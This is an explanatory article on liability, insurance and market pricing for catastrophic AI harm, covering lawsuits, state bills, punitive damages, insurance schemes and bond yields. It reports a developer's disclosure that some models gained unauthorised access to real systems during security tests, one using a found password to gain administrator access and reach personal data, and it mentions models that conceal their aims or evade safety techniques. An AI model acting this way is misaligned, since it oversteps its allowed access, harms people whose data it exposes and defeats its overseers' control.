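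Developers have found it hard to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Econofact notes that either sum was less than OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it already faced. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for developers, and could not afford to pay if one developer's mistake caused losses at many of its customers at once. A developer may sell the same model to thousands of firms, so one flaw could affect all of them at once, like the shared design flaw in the factory example.

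Some AI companies have considered setting investors' money aside to insure themselves. This would help if other creditors could not claim the money, but it would not add to what the company owns. Insurers could not add much at this scale either. In 2020, about $800 billion of capital backed American home, car and business insurance policies, less than half of what Anthropic alone was worth after its first day of trading.

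### What a victim would have to prove

In most American states, someone harmed by an AI system would probably have to sue for negligence or for a defective product. A negligence claim requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, and both would be difficult to prove after a catastrophe. The industry has no long-settled standard of good practice for a court to apply, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. If a terrorist had used the model, the developer could argue that the terrorist was the true cause, or that the same information was available elsewhere.

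Even the developer might not know what had happened. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI agents could work faster than human reviewers can follow, and that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In one case a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. The company traced these incidents and found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. An investigation would be much harder if the model had acted through thousands of copies, or if the disaster had destroyed the records.

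Product liability claims can be easier for victims to win, because for some defects the manufacturer is liable even if it took care. But courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

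### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have further weakened victims' claims for "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier developer that had published its safety procedures and a report on the model would no longer have been liable for critical harms it caused through carelessness, only for those it caused intentionally or recklessly.

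The shield would have applied only to the largest disasters, where a developer's assets already fall furthest short of the harm. A developer whose negligence did $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it, but if the damage had been $1.1 billion, it could have owed nothing.

American nuclear law also caps companies' liability, but it makes reactor owners pay about $16 billion first and give up most of their legal defences. The Illinois bill would have required developers only to publish documents, and would not have set up a fund for victims.

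OpenAI supported the bill at first, arguing that it would reduce serious risks and help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI later reversed its position, and the bill has not become law. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one leading developer took the threat of liability seriously enough to want relief from it, which is evidence that current law puts some pressure on developers.

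### State laws and federal proposals

The main state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information but change little about liability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is tiny next to the $20 billion that a delay might cost. Neither law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue or takes away existing ones, though a published safety plan could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless.

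Since January 2026, another Californian law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. Claimants still have to prove their case.

Federal proposals differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, such a rule could protect a developer whose model had helped a terrorist. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, as Stan notes, so the next Congress may favour a different approach.

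### How far the objections go

Many insurers and lawyers would reply that most AI harms are ordinary. Chatbots give bad advice, models reproduce copyrighted books, and agents delete files. Such losses are frequent enough to study and small enough to insure, and Anthropic could pay a $1.5 billion settlement even though its insurance did not cover all of it. Semafor reports that insurers learned to handle cyber risk after heavy early losses, and expects that experience to guide them with AI. But they handled cyber risk partly by raising premiums and narrowing cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to check customers' security, so they could charge for risk but did little to reduce it. A healthy insurance market for faulty chatbots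 may well appear within a few years, but it could do so without covering pandemics.

Reputation gives developers a further reason to be careful. Anthropic presents itself to business customers as the responsible choice, and a serious accident would damage that image even if no court found against it. This incentive probably works well for faults that customers notice, such as leaks of their data. In a catastrophe, it is limited in the same way as liability, because a company cannot lose more than its whole value. The developer in the earlier example decided against the delay even though it expected the catastrophe to destroy it. Some of the reputational damage would also fall on other developers, including careful ones. Anthropic warned investors that an incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry.

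Tort law can adapt too, as the Character.AI case and the Californian rule on autonomy suggest, but how much this would help depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose reform raised the chance that courts hold a negligent developer liable from 20 to 100 percent. If the developer kept its $1.75 trillion value, the share of the cost it could expect to pay would rise from 20 to 100 percent for $100 billion of harm, but only from 2 to 11 percent for $16 trillion of harm. Better liability law could therefore make developers pay for large accidents, but victims would still bear most of the cost of the very largest. Courts also adapt slowly, because they decide cases after people have been harmed, while AI changes every few months.

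The hardest objection is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, while many others think it far smaller, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from. Whatever the probability, a company worth $1.75 trillion can pay at most 11 percent of a $16 trillion loss. But whether that gap is worth closing depends on the probability. At one chance in 1,000 a year, the part of the expected loss that the company could not pay is about $14 billion a year, not much less than the $16.2 billion of revenue that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. At one in a million, it is about $14 million a year, which would hardly justify a new law.

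Insurers could reduce the uncertainty before a disaster happens. The US Treasury already asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. Insurers would learn how much they could lose under existing policies and which losses would occur together. They would still not know how often to expect those losses. Experts disagree about the frequency of nuclear accidents even after nearly seventy years of commercial reactors.

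## Proposals to put a price on AI catastrophe

Lawyers and economists have proposed several schemes to make AI developers bear more of the cost of a catastrophe. The schemes differ mainly in who pays and when. Some of the people who proposed them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Cristian Trout has worked on three of the schemes and is employed by the AI insurer AIUC, which he joined after writing the first two.

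### Making developers pay for near misses

One proposal would spare victims from having to prove that a developer was careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarises a model bill that the campaign group published in July 2026. A developer would be strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or badly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Illinois bill would have shielded developers at similar thresholds. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model.

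Strict liability makes it easier for plaintiffs to win a case, but it doesn't increase the assets the developer has to pay damages with, and plaintiffs can collect only after the catastrophe has happened.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Developers would then pay for catastrophic risk in advance, since nobody could collect after the catastrophe itself. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1 percent chance of a smaller accident that the developer could pay for. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages whenever such an accident happens, the developer expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophic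 risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and a hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it awards the patients $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each. That total is right only if an accident of this kind was almost certain. If the chance was 1 percent, the award would have to be $200 billion for the developer to expect a cost of $2 billion. At 0.1 percent, it would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

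A developer might also respond by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. If it cut their chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and left the catastrophic risk alone, a fixed award of $1 billion would cost it an average of $1 million instead of $10 million, although the world would be no safer. Weil's formula, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, tries to prevent this:

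*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

Here *S* is one victim's punitive damages, *N* is the expected catastrophic harm, *C_P* is the victim's ordinary compensation and *C_T* is all the compensation the developer could have expected to owe. If accidents become ten times rarer, *C_T* falls to a tenth of its previous value, the award rises to $10 billion and the average cost stays at $10 million. Weil also suggests estimating *C_T* from the harm the system has actually done, as in the drug trial, but then the award no longer rises as accidents become rarer.

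*E_P* measures how much the precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E_A* is the average for all such injuries. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, *E_P* is 1. If they cut the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth, it is 0.2. Developers therefore have the most to gain from preventing accidents that share a cause with a catastrophe. But a developer that eliminated every compensable accident would owe nothing, however much catastrophic risk remained. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method fails for dangers that are unlikely to give a warning. One example would be a model that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage.

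Juries would have to estimate *N*, with help from experts who test whether a model can cause a catastrophe and how likely it is to try. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to vary so much from case to case that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than safety. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. But his formula uses what a reasonable person would have estimated before the accident, so the jury could not raise the odds just because the accident happened.

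American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but if legislatures did it, developers could learn of the change before the first accident. Legislatures could also direct part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, an idea from Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

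### A capped liability that developers must insure

Trout proposes adapting the American nuclear liability scheme to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and victims could sue nobody else. If victims could sue others, one disaster could bring claims on policies held by the developer, its cloud provider and thousands of its customers, and the same insurer might have covered them all. The law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance for it, so the developer would pay a premium every year even if no disaster ever came.

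Trout gives another reason to make insurance compulsory, besides the size of developers' assets. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, so the company that most needs insurance would be the least inclined to buy it voluntarily. A premium would add an insurer's estimate of the risk to the developer's own.

The cap is harder to defend now than when Trout proposed it in 2024. He argued that it should be well above what a developer could pay, and that raising it much beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful. But $200 billion is now 11 percent of Anthropic's market value. A cap at that level would protect shareholders from damages the company might be able to pay, as the nuclear limit protects the shareholders of the largest utilities.

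Even $200 billion of cover would be expensive. If investors wanted an extra 8 percent a year for keeping the money ready, as in the wildfire example, the cover would cost $16 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the chance of a $200 billion loss were one in 1,000 each year, the expected annual loss would be only $200 million. Insurers could reduce the cost by using the same capital to back other risks, but a $200 billion claim would take a quarter of the $800 billion that backed American home, car and business insurance in 2020. A mandate would probably have to start with a far lower limit.

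### Insurers as private regulators

A premium reduces danger only if it depends on what the developer does. Insurers have sometimes also made an industry safer directly. Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and car insurers later paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Trout has tried to identify the conditions that produce such results. Insurers make more effort when they have a few large customers, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals do best. An insurer with no competitors can keep the benefit of its safety research, because no rival can use the findings to undercut it. The law also has to be clear and strict, because an insurer that can defeat claims in court has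 less need to prevent accidents.

The evidence on pollution fits part of this account. Studies Trout cites suggest insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes increased routine pollution. Insurers cannot simply wait to learn about a catastrophic risk from claims.

Insurers of frontier AI would have a few large customers, but the law is not settled. Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, through a specialised insurer or a mutual. He would not let them meet the requirement through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive could hardly refuse to cover its owner.

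Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in ways that lead developers to reduce them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, acknowledges one practice that worries the sceptics. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. The insurer was then likely to pay less, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout sees disclosure laws and strict liability as the only real remedy.

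He is more hopeful about the rest of cyber insurance's record. Insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires, but some now scan customers' systems continuously, and many require basic defences such as two-factor authentication. Cyber cover is profitable overall, which suggests that insurers can price the risk of the whole market even when they misjudge individual companies. Premiums based only on a developer's size would still discourage reckless growth, but they would give the developer no reason to add safeguards. CSIS is less optimistic about cyber insurance, concluding that insurers never learned to check customers' security.

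Both sides want better data, and Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators require standard reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. But such reports would mostly concern ordinary failures. The record of cyber insurance does too, because most policies have low limits or exclude the largest attacks. That record shows that insurers can make money covering a fast-changing technology, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would prevent a catastrophe.

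### A government fee set by surveying experts

If private insurers cannot cover a risk, the government can charge for it directly. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes requiring anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to buy an indemnity, a promise that the government will cover the damages. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate their probabilities in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from a training run at one in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million.

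Experts have little reason to think hard about a survey, and those who work for developers have a reason to lie. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, which pays people for answers that nobody can check. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how the other experts will answer. An opinion earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. In the usual version, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the opinion's actual share to its average predicted share, and experts receive a separate payment for accurate predictions.

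The method works because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. Suppose experts are asked whether a type of model is dangerous. If it is, 60 percent of them will have noticed warning signs in their own work, and if it is not, 20 percent will have. Everyone starts by thinking the two cases equally likely. An expert who has noticed signs now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and expects half the group to answer "yes". An expert who has noticed none expects only a third to do so. The first expert therefore believes that the group as a whole will underestimate the number of "yes" answers. The table gives the average score each expert can expect if everyone else is honest:

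| What the expert has noticed | Score for answering "yes" | Score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No warning signs | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Each respondent earns a larger reward by telling the truth, but a developer's reward may be tiny compared with what it would save if dishonest answers lowered its fee. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Independent experts would have to make up most of the respondents, and the government would fine anyone who colluded.

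The survey can reward experts for honest opinions, but if they all share the same mistake, they all score well and the fee is wrong. AI experts also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman (2025) cites in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. If one training run accounted for a thousandth of that risk, and the harm counted as only $10 trillion, the first figure would imply a fee of $500 million and the second a fee of $2.5 billion. The fee could therefore depend more on which experts were surveyed than on anything the developer did.

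American nuclear operators once paid the government an indemnity fee that depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so running the reactor more safely did not lower the fee. Trout wants AI fees to rise with computing power. Unless the survey also asked about each developer's precautions, a careful company and a careless one could pay the same fee for models of the same size.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The standard formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A project with a single $4 million contribution would get no public money. The aim is to fund research that helps all developers but that none would pay for alone. Companies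 could cheat by disguising one contribution as several.

### Developers who pay for one another's disasters

Friedman proposes that developers cover whatever damages a bankrupt rival cannot pay. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If one developer caused $1 trillion of damage and could pay only $200 billion, a rival that accounted for 30 percent of the remaining industry's measured risk would owe 30 percent of the $800 billion shortfall, or $240 billion. This liability should lead developers to inspect one another and share safety tools, which they now have little reason to give away.

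Each developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main remedy is to make rivals pay only after the company at fault has run out of money, so that its shareholders would lose as much as they would today. He admits that bankruptcy could be the wrong outcome if the company was close to a breakthrough in safety, or if a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. Regulators could make rivals pay earlier and treat the payments as loans, but the company would then have less reason to avoid risks.

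The rivals might not have the money either. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth about $4.95 trillion, less than a third of the cost of Covid to the United States. The catastrophe could also cut their income just when they had to pay, as a nuclear accident could for reactor owners. And the rivals would owe nothing unless victims first proved in court that the first company was liable.

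*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own together and pay into in advance. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared research. All three authors work for AIUC. Under Trout's earlier version of the plan, premiums would depend on each member's activities and risk, and no single member would control the board. If developers refused to join, the government could require them to have cover and make insurers provide it through a common pool.

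The main precedent for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers is the nuclear industry's, but American utilities mostly sold power in separate territories and had little to lose when a neighbour closed a reactor for repairs. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a member might vote for strict rules that slow a rival, or they might all agree on weak rules. Common ownership would not raise much capital either. If five developers each put in $10 billion, the mutual could pay 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, support a mutual but expect the largest losses to need government money as well.

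Developers have so far shown more interest in writing standards than in insuring one another. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could do some of what a mutual insurer does, but it would not have to pay if a member that met its standards caused a disaster.

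### Catastrophe bonds and a federal backstop

Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the missing capital. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for AI disasters. The yield each developer had to pay would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices. They assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Investors would add four to six times as much for bearing such an uncertain risk, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover every year.

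Reti and Weil suggest that five developers might each spend $10 million a year. That would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, or at most 0.05 percent of a $1 trillion loss. They hope the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, or at most 0.5 percent of that loss. Covering the full $1 trillion at their prices would cost $100 billion to $140 billion a year and tie up about 17 times as much money as all existing catastrophe bonds.

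The conditions for payment are also hard to write. Waiting for a court to assign blame could take years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. Tying it to total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame, but would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent losses. Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less about the models than developers do, so someone would still have to do the inspections an insurer needs. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

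CSIS proposes three layers of cover, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act: roughly $500 million of private insurance, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and federal money for losses above that. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) had suggested a similar combination of compulsory insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but collect data on AI incidents before deciding the details. It also wants the law to define a qualifying catastrophe precisely. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

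With an industry fund of $30 billion, the government would pay 97 percent of a $1 trillion loss. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if optimists are right and a private market develops without it. The government would then pay out nothing, but a free guarantee could still encourage developers to take more risk in the meantime. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could ask for premiums or security measures in return. Weil rejects the nuclear model altogether. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes to give them a reason to find out how.

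### Why some would rather license or ban

All these schemes let a developer proceed if it can pay. If a training run would earn $20 billion and the fee for its risk is $10 billion, the developer pays and goes ahead. But if the experts underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the expected harm was $100 billion and the run should not have happened. A licensing authority could have refused permission until the developer showed that the model was safe.

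Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators are unsure of firms' costs, a limit on quantity works better than a price if the harm rises steeply as firms do more, because a small error in the price can then be very damaging. If AI becomes uncontrollable beyond some level of ability, this argument favours a limit, but nobody knows where that level is.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung favour regulation by a public agency and see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until that regulation is in place. They warn that courts move slowly and that some developers may ignore the threat of damages. Weil accepts both concerns and proposes to address them with legislation and compulsory insurance. But he argues that regulators have to make the same estimates of risk as a jury, with less information, and that fixed rules give companies no reason to look for new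 safety methods. He also concedes that no set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability. People who think a catastrophe is likely can accept his criticism of regulation and conclude that such a ban is necessary.

A ban would give up any benefits the forbidden models could bring, and governments would have to enforce it everywhere. Liability is also hard to enforce across countries, though the problem is milder, because developers could move to countries with weaker laws and keep their assets there.

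A Connecticut law of June 2026 allows the state to license up to five private organisations to check AI systems, in a voluntary trial that starts in July 2027. A passing result will carry some weight as evidence in court. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this approach, sponsored a CSIS paper that recommends it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these inspectors have no money at stake, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous model may have to pay for the harm.

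### Which schemes charge before the catastrophe

The proposals ask developers for money at very different times:

| Proposal | What developers pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Damages, up to what they own | After the catastrophe |
| Punitive damages | Expected cost of a catastrophe | After a smaller accident |
| Capped liability with insurance | Premiums | Every year |
| Government indemnity | A fee based on expert estimates | At each training run |
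| Shared residual liability | Damages a rival cannot pay | After the catastrophe |
| Mutual insurer | Premiums | Every year |
| Catastrophe bonds | 10 to 14 percent of the cover | Every year |
| Federal backstop | Contributions to the industry fund | Depends on the law |

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect damages, so only a charge that developers pay beforehand can affect how carefully they guard against it. But insurance premiums would not reflect the risk of extinction, because insurers set them by the claims they expect to pay, and nobody would file claims after extinction. Bond investors likewise have no financial reason to ask for a higher yield to cover that risk. Insurance and bonds could still reduce it indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also help to prevent extinction.

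Weil's punitive damages and Trout's government fee could include extinction, because a court or an agency can put a value on it whether or not anyone would survive to claim. At $5 million per life, the figure the Congressional Budget Office used for nuclear accidents, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $40,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore add $40 billion to the fee for a training run, but nothing to an insurer's premium.

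## Bond yields, bets on extinction and the pricing of AI catastrophe

Insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, but other prices might reflect it. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so their fears could raise interest rates. Economists have looked for evidence of such fears in bets, bond yields and share prices.

### Paying the pessimist first

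An ordinary bet on extinction cannot work, because if the pessimist wins, nobody is left to pay or be paid. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, got round this by having Caplan pay in advance. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

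*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet on the same terms, between Caplan and Greg Colbourn, for $250 against $500. Colbourn has also taken €10,000 from another sceptic. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the sceptic put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and thought it about 90 percent likely to end in doom.

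These bets are in effect loans. Doubling the money over 13 years is equivalent to interest of 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3 percent above inflation, he would owe only $147 in 2030, and extinction would cancel that debt too. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100, extinction would make his savings worthless as well, so he needs to compare only the payoffs if the world survives. If his savings would earn 3 percent above inflation, the bet is better when Yudkowsky is more than 73 percent likely to pay in that case, however likely extinction is. The terms can therefore reflect borrowing costs and trust more than the probability of extinction.

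Trust is a problem because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to set money aside for repayment. Caplan could have asked Yudkowsky to lock up $200 as security, but that would have left Yudkowsky with $100 less to spend before the end than if he had never made the bet. A borrower's reputation may be enough security for a $100 bet, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a $100 million one.

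### Why both utopia and extinction should raise interest rates

Anyone who borrows at the market interest rate makes a similar bet, since they get money now and have to repay it only if the world still exists. If many people expected extinction, they would want to borrow more and save less, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of very fast growth would have the same effect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today. Their argument extends the Ramsey rule, which economists also use to discount climate damage:

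*r = δ + m + μg*

The new term, *m*, is the yearly risk of death, and *r* is now the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Impatience (*δ*) and the growth term (*μg*) are unchanged. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent and *μ* equal to 1, the real rate is 2 percent. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction raises it to about 3 percent. If AI instead made the economy grow by 30 percent a year, with no extinction risk, the rate would be 31 percent.

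Low real rates are therefore evidence against both outcomes, although a high rate would not show which of them investors expected. The effect of extinction risk depends heavily on timing. The table shows roughly how much a given chance of extinction would add to the yearly yield on a bond that matures at the end of the period, if the risk were the same every year:

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
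|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. If investors expected that risk over the next decade, the effect on bond yields would be hard to miss. Spread over thirty years, the same risk would add at most one percentage point to yields, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide.

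To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their yearly growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, so yields are a poor guide to whether investors expect growth of 2 or 3 percent. Nobody has observed a modern economy growing by 30 percent a year, but even if rates rose by only half a point for each point of growth, such growth would add about 15 points to real rates.

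The formula also leaves out precautionary saving. If AI makes the future harder to predict, people may save more, which lowers interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' version with uncertain growth, a standard deviation in growth of about 14 percent a year would cancel the effect of a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what the growth consists of. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable to people who are already rich, giving them reason to keep saving. This weakens the argument that growth would raise interest rates, but not the argument that extinction risk would.

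### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi in which people saved more after AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, or after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about survival. But people who expect to die soon may still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave no heirs, so fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison.

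In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) found that Americans saved much less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater, but did not consider the result conclusive. In the published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) tried several measures of the threat, including the Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists sets to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. But the American economy changed in many other ways during the Cold War, so a link between fear and saving over time could be a coincidence.

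Comparing countries avoids some of this difficulty. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, studied 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower, after controlling for other influences on saving.

That effect looks too large. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more, and by 1989 only 29 percent did. If Slemrod's 10 percent means ten percentage points and the same relationship held over time, American private saving should have risen by about 9 percent of income, but it did not. Other causes may have pushed saving down, but an estimate from only 19 countries can easily be too large.

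*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), which reports those poll figures, also compares individuals using telephone surveys from 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence that fear affects saving, but it doesn't show how much interest rates would respond. Nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, some of whom would benefit from their savings.

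### What long-term bonds yield now

Inflation-protected US government bonds, called TIPS, give a direct measure of real interest rates. Lange reported on 6 December that 10-year TIPS yielded 2.95 percent above inflation (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Kotok reported that the 30-year yield reached 3.02 percent in August, and said that yields around 3 percent had not been seen for 25 years (*The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

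At the end of 2022 the ten-year real yield was 1.6 percent. If fear of extinction explained the whole increase since then, investors would now put the chance of extinction within ten years at about 13 percent. If expected growth explained all of it, with *μ* equal to 1, they would expect annual growth to be about 1.35 percentage points higher.

Other explanations account for much of the rise. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, describes heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, which have to offer higher yields to attract lenders. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). ING analysts attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors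 expected faster growth, and considered inflation and government deficits more important, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed the 30-year real yield, which was 2.75 percent in March when he spoke. He said it was high by recent standards but far below what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's expectations about AI. He took the yield as evidence against growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, in the near future, but thought interest rates would make it hard to tell whether investors expected 5 percent. Yields have risen a little since then, but not nearly enough to change his conclusion about faster growth.

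### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed when investors learned something about AI. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, using a regression to separate releases that came close together. To test whether chance could explain the changes, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

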